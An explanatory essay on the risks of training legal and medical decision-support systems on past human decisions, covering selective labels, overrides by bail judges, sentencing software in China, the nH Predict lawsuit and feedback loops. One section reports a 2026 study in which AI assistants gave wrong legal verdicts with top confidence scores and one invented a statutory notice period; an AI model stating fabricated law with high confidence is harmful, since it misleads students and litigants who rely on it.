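The High Court attributed the low range partly to *Kaye*, a 1986 appeal in which judges cut a six-year sentence to four and a half years. Those judges noted that the average for the offence was probably about three years, but acknowledged that many members of the public would want heavier punishment. The High Court said "the gravitational pull exerted by Kaye" then held later sentences down.

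Analysis of the sentences alone could not have shown that they were too low. The judges relied on Parliament's decision in 1997 to raise the maximum from 20 years to 25, and on the courts' improved understanding of how such crimes harm children. Neither judgment was about software, but a system trained on those Victorian sentences would have suggested similarly low ones and scored well for it.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

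To avoid copying mistaken decisions, a developer might train a system on what happened afterwards, such as whether defendants on bail came back to court. But courts learn this only about people they release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses this problem, called *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are missing.

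Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the record. At the hearing, 20 of them bring an employer who vouches for them, which the record has no field for. Judges release those 20, and two miss their court date. Judges detain the other 80, of whom 40 would have missed theirs. If all 100 had been released, 42% would have missed their date, but a model trained on the released defendants estimates 10%. Let *x* be the recorded facts, *y* = 1 mean a missed date, and *d* = 1 mean release. A court deciding whom to release needs P(*y* = 1 | *x*), but the model estimates P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *d* = 1).

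The standard correction gives extra weight to released people from groups that judges seldom release. Each one counts 1 / P(*d* = 1 | *x*) times, or five times here. The weighted group then has the same mix of recorded facts as all defendants, but this can't fix the error in this example, because the released defendants differed from the others in a way the record doesn't show. Counting 20 people five times each still gives 10%.

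The correction also fails if judges never release anyone in a group, because there is nobody in that group to count more heavily. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model trained only on released defendants will still produce a risk estimate for that defendant, extrapolated from people charged with other crimes.

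Every decided case has a decision, so a model trained to predict decisions has no missing labels, though some of those decisions may be mistaken. A developer who instead trains the model to predict real events will lack labels for many people.

The later event may also be a poor substitute for what the decision-maker cares about. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites a health program that used patients' predicted costs to choose who should get extra care. Black patients in the United States often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so the program could favour healthier white patients over sicker Black ones.

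### Outcomes that the decision changed

Even when every outcome is known, the past decisions may have influenced those outcomes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), for example, describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. One of the models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

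Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors knew this and usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. Suppose that under ordinary care 20% of patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of other patients, and that intensive care cuts the 20% to 5%. The recorded death rates would then be 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else.

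Both figures are true of past patients, so a test on other patients from the same hospitals would confirm them. They stay true only while doctors keep treating asthma as an emergency. If a hospital used the model to send home patients it rated low-risk, the death rate among those with asthma would rise towards 20%.

The researchers noticed the asthma pattern because it was in a model made of readable rules. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but they decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody would spot. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that displays the effect of each fact, so a doctor can see the effect of asthma and correct it if they already know it is wrong.

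Child protection has a similar problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues note in a 2021 paper that when someone reports a family to a hotline and a social worker visits, the visit itself may make the child safer. Families that hotline workers rightly thought dangerous can then look safe in the record.

### Trusting experts where they agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert decisions to fill in missing outcomes, but only where the experts agree. In the 2018 version, the developer trains a model to predict what the experts decide. If the model gives a case less than, say, a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, the developer assumes the experts were right and enters the outcome they expected as the label. For example, a defendant whom practically every judge would detain goes into the training data as someone who would have missed court.

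De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers choose which reports to investigate, and the method had to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. On the real data the method made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few reports that call workers would almost certainly reject. It did much better on partly artificial data, but they had set the labels in that data so that confident rejections were always correct, so this result shows that the method works if that assumption is true.

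Usually only one expert has seen each case, so a decision may be easy to predict because one person always handles that kind of case and decides it the same way. To account for this, the 2021 version estimates how much a prediction would change if each expert's past cases counted slightly more. If the prediction depends heavily on one or two people, the method doesn't treat it as agreement. The model learns from the experts where the method finds agreement, and from the outcomes elsewhere. In the hotline data, this significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that removal from home doesn't capture.

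De-Arteaga and colleagues say that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out. They suggest checking whether the agreed decisions affect demographic groups unequally, which might have revealed a problem at St George's. This check probably wouldn't reveal the mistake in the deposit record, which has no obvious connection with race or sex. With a 95% threshold, the method wouldn't treat adjudicators as agreeing on the audited cases, because landlords won only 85% of them. If adjudicators had ignored wear and tear more consistently and landlords had won 97%, the method would have accepted the labels.

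### Comparing decision-makers

Another approach uses disagreement among judges, who must receive similar cases, ideally because the court assigns cases at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit this approach to two 2017 papers on bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues.

Suppose that a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90. The strict judge releases 70, and 12 of them miss their court date. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and removes the 20 that the model ranks as riskiest. If only 8 of the remaining 70 missed court, the model's selection led to fewer missed court dates than the strict judge's, with the same number released. The researcher doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because all 90 defendants were actually released.

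The comparison depends on the two judges' cases being alike. It also provides no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

No later event shows whether an adjudicator decided a deposit dispute correctly, but the operator can still compare adjudicators. If the operator assigns files at random and one adjudicator finds for landlords with signed inventories 90% of the time and another 50%, differences between their files probably don't explain the gap. Rereading a few files from each might show that only the second adjudicator considers wear and tear. If every adjudicator made the same mistake, their rates would be similar and the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

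### Deciding a sample again

A more direct check is to have experts decide a random sample of old files without seeing the original outcome or the system's suggestion, since either might influence them. Appealed cases can't serve as the sample because they aren't selected at random.

A small sample of files is enough to reveal a large error. If experts redecided 100 randomly chosen disputes from the 400 with signed inventories and always reached the correct outcome, they would find for about 40 landlords. The number would fall between 32 and 48 in about 19 samples out of 20, far from the 85 that the system predicts. Detecting smaller errors requires much larger samples, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that suitable experts are scarce and the files are often sensitive.

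The method assumes that the experts are better judges than the original adjudicators, or at least don't overlook the same things. A panel recruited from the same office might also ignore wear and tear, and so confirm the 85%. The operator can reduce this risk by using outsiders and requiring them to answer each legal question separately, including whether ordinary use explains the damage. If two experts decide each file independently, the operator can also see how much to expect careful people to disagree.

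### Removing decisions known to be wrong

When a higher court overrules a decision, the operator can remove it from the record. This assumes that someone appealed and someone keeps track of the result. Removing the decision also leaves in place the later ones that followed it. An operator who deleted *Kaye* from a sentencing record would still have three decades of sentences that *Kaye* had helped to keep low.

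Deletion can also distort the percentages. Suppose the operator deletes all 180 wrong decisions from the audited group. That leaves 160 landlord wins and 60 tenant wins, so the system gives landlords a 73% chance of winning, when the correct figure is 40%. The figure is too high because tenants should have won all the deleted cases. The operator has to relabel those cases "tenant" instead of deleting them, which requires knowing the right outcome as well as knowing that the decision was wrong.

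Correcting the labels would give the right percentage for the group, but the system would still suggest the same outcome for all 400 landlords. To tell a worn carpet from a burned one, it would also need a field for wear and tear.

### Whether a consistent system errs less than inconsistent people

Supporters of these systems can reply that they should be compared with human adjudicators, who also make mistakes, and that a consistent system may make fewer. This is sometimes true. Suppose the law says that an unsigned inventory is never enough. Adjudicators then got 180 of those 300 disputes right. A system trained on their decisions follows the majority and suggests "tenant" every time, so it gets all 300 right, even though 40% of its labels were wrong.

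If an unsigned inventory is instead always enough under the law, adjudicators decided 120 disputes correctly and the system gets all of them wrong. A system that suggests the more likely outcome applies the majority's decision to every similar case, whether the majority was right or wrong. In the audited group, adjudicators who mostly ignored wear and tear still found for 60 of the 240 tenants who deserved to win. They were right in 220 of the 400 disputes, while an adjudicator who always followed the system would be right in 160.

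The reply therefore depends on two conditions. In each group of cases with the same recorded details, adjudicators must have favoured the right side more often than not. Exceptions that are missing from the record, such as burst pipes, must also be rarer than the adjudicators' mistakes. If 10% of a group are such exceptions, the system will be wrong in 10% of the group. That improves on adjudicators who are wrong in 20% of those cases, but not on adjudicators who are wrong in 5%.

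Both papers by De-Arteaga and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical models predicted better than experts. The 2021 paper adds that researchers typically assume the recorded outcome is exactly what the decision-maker cares about. This research is also mainly about events that later prove a forecast right or wrong, but no such event follows an adjudicator's decision about whether a carpet was worn or damaged.

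A consistent error is at least easier to demonstrate. Nobody could have expected an honest result from asking the St George's selectors to grade the same applicant twice, once as a white man and once as a woman from an ethnic minority, but Collier ran that test on the program in a few minutes. He wrote in reply to a reader that racism affected many institutions, and that St George's differed because someone could measure it there.

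But the program had been in use for four years by then. According to Collier, a senior committee had reviewed it before the school adopted it and seen nothing wrong, and when Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained. The Commission recommended that everyone who takes part in a selection process that uses a program be responsible for finding out what it contains.

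## Do people notice when a suggestion does not fit?

Most institutions that use these systems leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the suggestions that don't fit. For the tenant with the burst pipe, that person is the only safeguard, because the system has no field for the pipe. The adjudicator has to recognise that the pipe outweighs the 85% and then be willing to depart from the suggestion.

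### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described a case of a suggestion that does not fit in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, but nobody sensible would keep the 90% estimate.

A broken leg is easy to confirm and practically settles the question. Most facts that tempt people to override a formula are neither that easy to confirm nor that decisive. The deposit record shows how strong such a fact must be, if we assume this time that adjudicators decided every past case correctly. A landlord with a signed inventory and photographs has odds of 17 to 3. To make the tenant the likelier winner, a new fact must be more than 5.7 times (17 ÷ 3) as common among tenants who deserve to win as among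 those who don't. Suppose long, detailed statements are twice as common among deserving tenants. A long statement cuts the landlord's odds to 8.5 to 3, or 74%, so the right suggestion is still "landlord". Tenants won all eight burst-pipe disputes, so a burst pipe easily meets the threshold.

An adjudicator who follows the suggestion in all 400 of these disputes is right in 340, or 85%. One who overrides it only for the eight burst pipes is right in 348, or 87%. Suppose she also overrides it in 40 other disputes, on hunches that carry no information. The suggestion to find for the landlord was right in about 35 of those. Her accuracy therefore drops to about 80%, which is lower than if she had never overridden the suggestion, even though she caught every burst pipe.

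### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Real decision-makers often resemble that last adjudicator. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites research in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. It also cites a study in which many doctors who departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But another study it cites found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

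One study covers bail in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. The law there lets judges consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so a judge who overrides the algorithm can't defend the decision by citing another legal aim.

A judge might want to release more people than the algorithm would, though, without disagreeing about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. This comparison runs into the selective labels problem again, because the judge had detained some of those people and nobody knows how they would have behaved if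 released.

To fill the gap, they used the fact that defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 11%. Extending that trend gives an estimate of 12% for a judge who released everyone.

By this measure, overriding the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to choose which recommendations to override.

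The remaining tenth of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court couldn't identify them by counting overrides. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded information alone. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, which suggests that the unrecorded facts helped them, while the other judges did worse than the model's imitation of them.

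The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, who cared more about mental health, drug use and money. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

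The size of the effect depends on extending those lines correctly, although other ways of extending them gave similar results. The study also counts all of a judge's overrides together. Like the adjudicator with 48 overrides, some of the weaker judges may have recognised every real broken leg they met and lost the benefit on their other overrides.

### Unfamiliar cases

Two experiments from 2021 tested more directly whether people become warier when a case is unlike a model's training data. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin found that participants relied on the model more for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones. One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases are harder for people too, so they rely on whatever help they have.

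In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*, Liu, Lai and Tan used several prediction tasks, including whether a defendant would reoffend. People with a model's advice tended to do worse than the model alone, but the gap was smaller on cases unlike the model's training data, where the model was less accurate. The gap could shrink for that reason even if nobody noticed that the cases were unusual.

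The participants in both experiments were laypeople. A trained judge might be more careful, but a language model's fluent draft may be more persuasive than a predicted label.

### Confident mistakes about Indian contract law

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested whether AI assistants sound less sure when they're wrong, as a reader of such a draft might hope. They tested three assistants in early 2026: ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the free version of the search assistant Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp, which many Indians already have on their phones.

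John and colleagues wrote 60 short disputes, mostly based on well-known cases, and removed the names and dates so that an assistant couldn't recognise them. They told each assistant to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The last ten disputes were mainly about a 2018 amendment on specific performance, which is an order to carry out a contract instead of paying compensation. Courts used to have discretion over whether to order this, and the amendment made it the normal remedy, with some exceptions.

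| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and acceptance (10 cases) | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Capacity and consent (10) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Consideration and lawful purpose (10) | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Discharge and frustration (10) | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Damages and contract terms (10) | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Specific performance and the 2018 amendment (10) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Right answers out of 60 | 53 | 46 | 41 |
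| Wrong answers | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Average confidence, all answers | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

John and colleagues think the assistants did worst on the amended law because older judgments vastly outnumber newer ones in their training text. They call this "precedent overfitting" and accept that their test can't establish it. The scores are only weak evidence that the amendments caused the difficulty at all. Each assistant got just one more case wrong in that category than in the previous one, on settled damages law, and one of the ten cases was a control about older contract law.

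Meta AI got 19 of the 60 cases wrong, and it gave every wrong answer a confidence score of 9 or 10. The paper's headline figure of 31.7% is these errors as a share of all 60 cases. Meta AI's average confidence over all 60 answers was 9.1, so a user couldn't have used the scores to tell its good answers from its bad ones. ChatGPT was the most accurate, but more than half of its errors also scored 9 or above. John and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to give a definite verdict as a senior judge may have pushed these scores up.

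In one dispute, the right answer was that the law was unsettled, because India's Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that the amendment didn't apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that ruling in late 2024. Meta AI treated the question as settled, with a confidence of 10. In another dispute, a buyer had hired someone else to finish a job without giving the seller the 30 days' written notice that the law requires. Perplexity invented a seven-day period instead.

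John and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether students know when the AI is wrong. They surveyed 380 Indian law students about their own habits but never showed them the assistants' answers, so they couldn't test this. About 79% of the students said they had come across a case citation that an AI had made up, and 53% said they only sometimes check an AI's answers. Students who had seen several fake citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none.

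John and colleagues suggest that being caught out teaches students to check. It is equally possible that students who check more find more fakes. Checking that a case exists wouldn't be enough for the recalled ruling, because it is a real Supreme Court judgment. The student would also have to find out what happened to it two years later.

### When a recommendation changes the cost of a decision

Someone who does notice a misfit may still follow the suggestion because departing from it is risky. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that decisions changed even where the algorithm's predictions of risk had not. The judges had therefore learned nothing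 new about the defendant. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with someone else.

Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Soon afterwards they followed them about as often as before. The temporary increase hardly changed misconduct.

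### Agreement in Shanghai's 206 system

Prosecutors and judges in Shanghai use the 206 system throughout a criminal case. It weighs more than 50 facts, from the suspect's job history to whether the victim has forgiven them, then finds similar cases and recommends a sentence. Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* uses data from the city's prosecutors. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors proposed with the system's help and 65.6% of those proposed without it. Cases handled with the system also took 23% less time.

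A prosecutor and a judge who consult the same past cases will tend to agree whether or not those cases were rightly decided, so their agreement does not show that the system helps prosecutors propose better sentences. If courts have usually given two years for a certain kind of theft, the prosecutor will ask for two years and the judge will find that normal, even if the right sentence is one year or three. Prosecutors may also have used the system more for simple cases, in which judges usually accept the proposal anyway. To find out whether the sentences were better, someone would have to decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the recommendation.

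In Wu and Lin's fieldwork, prosecutors who saw the system's number first had great difficulty moving away from it, even when the facts called for a different sentence. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Prosecutors may also show the number to the suspect during plea negotiations, and 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through the plea procedure. By the time a judge sees a proposed sentence, the prosecutor and the defendant may both have settled on it because of the same prediction.

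According to Wu and Lin, the system also makes it easier to avoid responsibility. If a recommended sentence turns out to be wrong, the prosecutor, the judge and the developer can each blame one of the others, but someone who departs from the recommendation can't shift the blame this way.

### Alerts for judges who depart from past cases

Some Chinese courts have built that pressure into their procedures. Senior judges used to approve their colleagues' rulings before release. The Supreme People's Court abolished this practice in the reforms of 2014–2017 but worried that unsupervised judges would treat similar cases differently. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* describes the replacement, which requires judges to search for similar cases before ruling. Some courts also developed an "abnormal judgment warning", which alerts a judge's superiors when a ruling differs greatly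 from those in similar cases. At first the courts used it mainly for criminal sentences.

Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* reports from more recent fieldwork that these alerts are triggered by draft judgments, and that the judge must justify a departure to the court's leadership before going ahead. Some platforms also propose a correction. The court's internal authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. Judges in one Jiangsu province court said the software that drafts their opinions offered "multiple-choice justice".

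This kind of alert responds to an unusual outcome, and a broken-leg case is one that ought to have an unusual outcome. In the deposit record, the alert would go off for all 60 cases that tenants won against a signed inventory with photographs, including the eight with burst pipes, and for none of the 340 cases that landlords won. An adjudicator who overlooked a burst pipe and found for the landlord would therefore get no alert.

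Still, the bail study gives courts a reason to want some check on overrides. If nine judges in ten lose accuracy when they depart from an algorithm, having to explain themselves might stop some of the worst departures. That would depend on whether the leadership accepts "a pipe burst upstairs" more readily than "the tenant seemed honest". Luo thinks the procedure creates a presumption against all independent reasoning. If the search is poor, a judge may also have to justify departing from cases that were never comparable. Judges interviewed for The Diplomat's article said the "similar" cases weren't similar enough to be much use.

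In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing software that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape, based on earlier sentences. Judges can choose a different sentence. As in Shanghai, a high rate of agreement would not show that the recommendations were good, because a judge could be anchored by the recommended sentence or could think it right.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

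An American lawsuit concerns more direct pressure. UnitedHealth, which owns the country's largest health insurer, runs private plans for older people under the public Medicare program. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool, nH Predict, for patients who need nursing care after a hospital stay. According to the complaint, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients to estimate how long the patient will need care.

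Families of former patients sued in November 2023. They allege that the insurer used these estimates to end payment against doctors' advice, disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates, and told staff not to show the reports to patients or their doctors. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer decided that he could go home, although a physical therapist's notes allegedly still described his muscles as paralysed and weak. He stayed in care until his death about a year later and paid about $150,000 himself.

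A naviHealth spokesman told CBS News, in *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, that the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need and that coverage follows Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the insurer says that only its medical directors make coverage decisions.

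Internal documents reported by the news site STAT would, if accurate, help explain why a reviewer might not depart from the estimate. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Applied to each patient, that would allow less than five hours' difference on a 20-day stay. If the goal was an average, staff could keep one patient longer only by sending others home sooner. Either way, a therapist's notes about one man's muscles would have had very little effect on how long he stayed.

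The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and no one would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower than 90%. But if hardly anyone appeals, the insurer will hear about very few of its mistakes.

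In February 2025 the judge ruled that federal law blocks most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurer had promised in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the families say it broke that promise.

*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also produce performance and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend care, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. The order cites a Senate staff report which found that the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted the tool in 2019. A higher denial rate doesn't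 necessarily mean more wrong denials, and the order leaves open whether nH Predict decides coverage at all.

The families want to sue on behalf of everyone affected, which needs the court's approval. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question. On 10 August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed a week later, argues that the request came far too late and treats approval of the class action as still to come.

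### Deciding first, and seeing the past cases

Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an opinion before they consult the system, to reduce anchoring. They haven't tested this. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which John and colleagues cite, found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance on it, but the participants weren't judges deciding real cases.

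In a deposit dispute, an adjudicator could write down a provisional winner and the main reason before seeing the 85%. If she has written "tenant, because a pipe burst upstairs", she is less likely to forget the pipe when she sees the suggestion, and anyone who reviews the decision later can check her reason. This doesn't help an adjudicator who missed the pipe on first reading. It also doesn't make anyone a better judge of which facts matter, so most of the bail judges would probably still override for bad reasons. Writing down a reason also takes time, and many institutions bought the system to save time.

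A system could also show the past cases themselves and how they differ from the new one. An adjudicator who sees that none of the 20 closest disputes involved water is more likely to ask whether they apply. Some indirect evidence supports giving people more than a number. According to Angelova and colleagues, a 2023 study of radiologists found that an algorithm's predictions didn't make them more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information. But in the experiments by Liu, Lai and Tan, interactive explanations led people to rate the help as more useful without improving their decisions much. A list of differences can also hide the one that matters, and the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested were poor at picking it out.

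### Letting the affected person see the suggestion

The person whose case is being decided is often the most likely to know about an unusual fact that makes a suggestion wrong. In Shanghai, defence lawyers can't use the 206 system or challenge its algorithms, and often don't know that prosecutors have used it. The American Arbitration Association lets the parties correct its AI arbitrator's summaries but not its draft award. In Sabah, by contrast, a defence lawyer knew about the sentencing software and objected to it in court on constitutional grounds.

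Wu and Lin want defence lawyers to have the same tools as prosecutors. A lawyer who could see the similar cases a recommended sentence was based on might point out that none of those defendants had, say, acted under threat. Similarly, a tenant who learned that the system had compared only the landlord's paperwork would have an obvious reason to mention the pipe.

Access helps only people who can use it. If the complaint against UnitedHealth is right about appeals, very few patients challenge even a decision that costs them tens of thousands of dollars. A tenant disputing a few hundred pounds is hardly more likely to study a list of past cases. The operator could more easily ask every tenant, before the adjudicator sees any suggestion, whether something other than their own use of the flat could have caused the damage.

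## How do suggestions enter the next record?

When an adjudicator follows a suggestion to rule for the landlord, the ruling adds a landlord win to the record. When the operator retrains the model, that win counts as further evidence that landlords with this kind of paperwork should win, even if the adjudicator's only reason for the ruling was the suggestion.

### One round of the loop

In the 400 disputes with a signed inventory and photographs, landlords won 85%, but the auditor found that only 40% should have won. Let *m* be the correct share, 40%, and let *a* be the follow rate, the share of cases in which adjudicators adopt the suggestion whatever the merits. Suppose that in all other cases they now decide correctly, perhaps because the audit reminded them about wear and tear. The system suggests "landlord" every time, so landlords win all the followed cases and a share *m* of the rest:

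next share = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

At a follow rate of 80%, adjudicators follow the suggestion in 320 of the next 400 disputes, and landlords win all of them. Landlords also win 32 of the other 80, for a total of 352 wins, or 88%. Of the 240 tenants who should have won, 192 lose, compared with 180 before the system was in use. Meanwhile, the system's accuracy, measured against the labels, rises from 85% to 88%.

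If the new record replaces the old one, the retrained system suggests "landlord" again, and the record after that also shows 88%. The wrong suggestion survives as long as landlords keep winning more than half of the cases:

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m* > 1/2, which means *a* > (1/2 − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 40%, the right-hand side is 0.1 / 0.6, or 1/6.

| Follow rate | Landlords' share in the next record | Next suggestion | Deserving tenants who lose |
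|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | Tenant | 0 of 240 |
| 10% | 46% | Tenant | 24 of 240 |
| 50% | 70% | Landlord | 120 of 240 |
| 80% | 88% | Landlord | 192 of 240 |

Once the suggestion switches to "tenant", the loop works against landlords. At a follow rate of 80%, landlords would win only 8% of these disputes, though they deserve to win 40%.

The 1/6 threshold assumes that each record replaces the last, that the system suggests the majority outcome, and that adjudicators are as likely to follow a bad suggestion as a good one. If they reject bad suggestions more often than good ones, the error is easier to correct. The threshold also assumes that adjudicators decide correctly when they don't follow a suggestion. If they still overlooked wear and tear as often as before in those cases, landlords would win 97% of the next 400 disputes. With its 95% threshold, De-Arteaga and colleagues' method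 of trusting experts where they agree could then accept the labels, even though the system had produced much of the agreement.

### Following a percentage

The error can fade if the system shows a percentage and adjudicators lean towards the landlord in proportion to it. The formula then becomes

next share = *a* × (current share) + (1 − *a*) × *m*

At a follow rate of 80%, the landlords' share falls from 85% to 76%, then to 69%, and drops below half in the seventh new record. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If outcomes depend partly on the model's own prediction and partly on something the model can't influence, which Hardt calls a stable signal, retraining moves the model towards the signal. This holds even when predictions influence outcomes very strongly, provided that the training penalises large predictions enough. In general,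 the model recovers the ranking of cases, but the absolute numbers can still be off.

Hardt also shows how to calculate the strength of the influence from three successive versions of a model. In the example, the share falls by 9 points and then by 7.2. The second change is 80% of the first, so the follow rate is 80%, and solving the formula for *m* gives 40%. An operator could apparently find the correct share this way without rereading any files.

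The same calculation fails if adjudicators follow the majority outcome. The three shares are then 85%, 88% and 88%. The second change is zero, so the operator would conclude that the system has no influence and that 88% is correct. Real adjudicators probably fall between the two patterns, since many people would read both 60% and 85% as "landlord". Hardt notes that the calculation also fails if the influence or the cases change over time.

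### Keeping the old cases

Operators often add new decisions to the old ones instead of replacing them, which slows the loop in both directions. At a follow rate of 10%, a fresh record of 400 disputes is enough to switch the suggestion to "tenant". If the operator keeps the original 400, the switch takes more than 3,500 new disputes, because landlords won 85% of the original disputes and still win 46% of the new ones.

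The delay is far longer when adjudicators see a percentage and lean towards an outcome in proportion to it. Hardt studied language models trained on a mixture of fresh human text and text from earlier models. If each mixture contains only fresh text and the latest model's output, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. If developers keep the text from all earlier rounds, the error shrinks roughly as *t* to the power of minus the fresh share, where *t* is the number of rounds. With 20% fresh text, halving the remaining error takes about 32 times as many rounds as have already passed. If the deposit record follows the same mathematics, with 400 disputes added each round and a follow rate of 80%, the switch to "tenant" comes after about 2,600 rounds instead of seven.

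### Calibrated to its own effects

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it changes what it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies the kind found in the deposit record, where the prediction affects a case's outcome but not its facts.

Perdomo and colleagues formalized the subject mathematically in 2020. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), they defined *performative stability* as a point where predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them, so retraining changes nothing. Hardt writes that early results showed that retraining reaches such a point if the model's influence is small.

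The 88% is a stable point of this kind. If a system gives landlords an 88% chance of winning and suggests "landlord", they will win 88% of the time. The system therefore passes a calibration test on entirely new cases, even though fewer than half of those landlords deserved to win. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest possible average error on them, so calibration is a weak guarantee even by the theory's own standard. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues against treating stability as the goal at all, and calls for institutions to keep examining how people use a model.

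### Police patrols

The best-known proof that such a loop can run away concerns software that decides where to send police. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model one officer and two areas. Each day the officer picks an area at random, with probability proportional to the number of incidents already recorded there. Any crime the officer discovers is added to the record, and nothing is recorded for the other area that day.

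If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the starting counts. In a simulation of two areas based on drug crime in Oakland, California, the model eventually sent all patrols to an area that should have received 56.7% of them. Crimes reported by residents weakened the effect but did not remove it.

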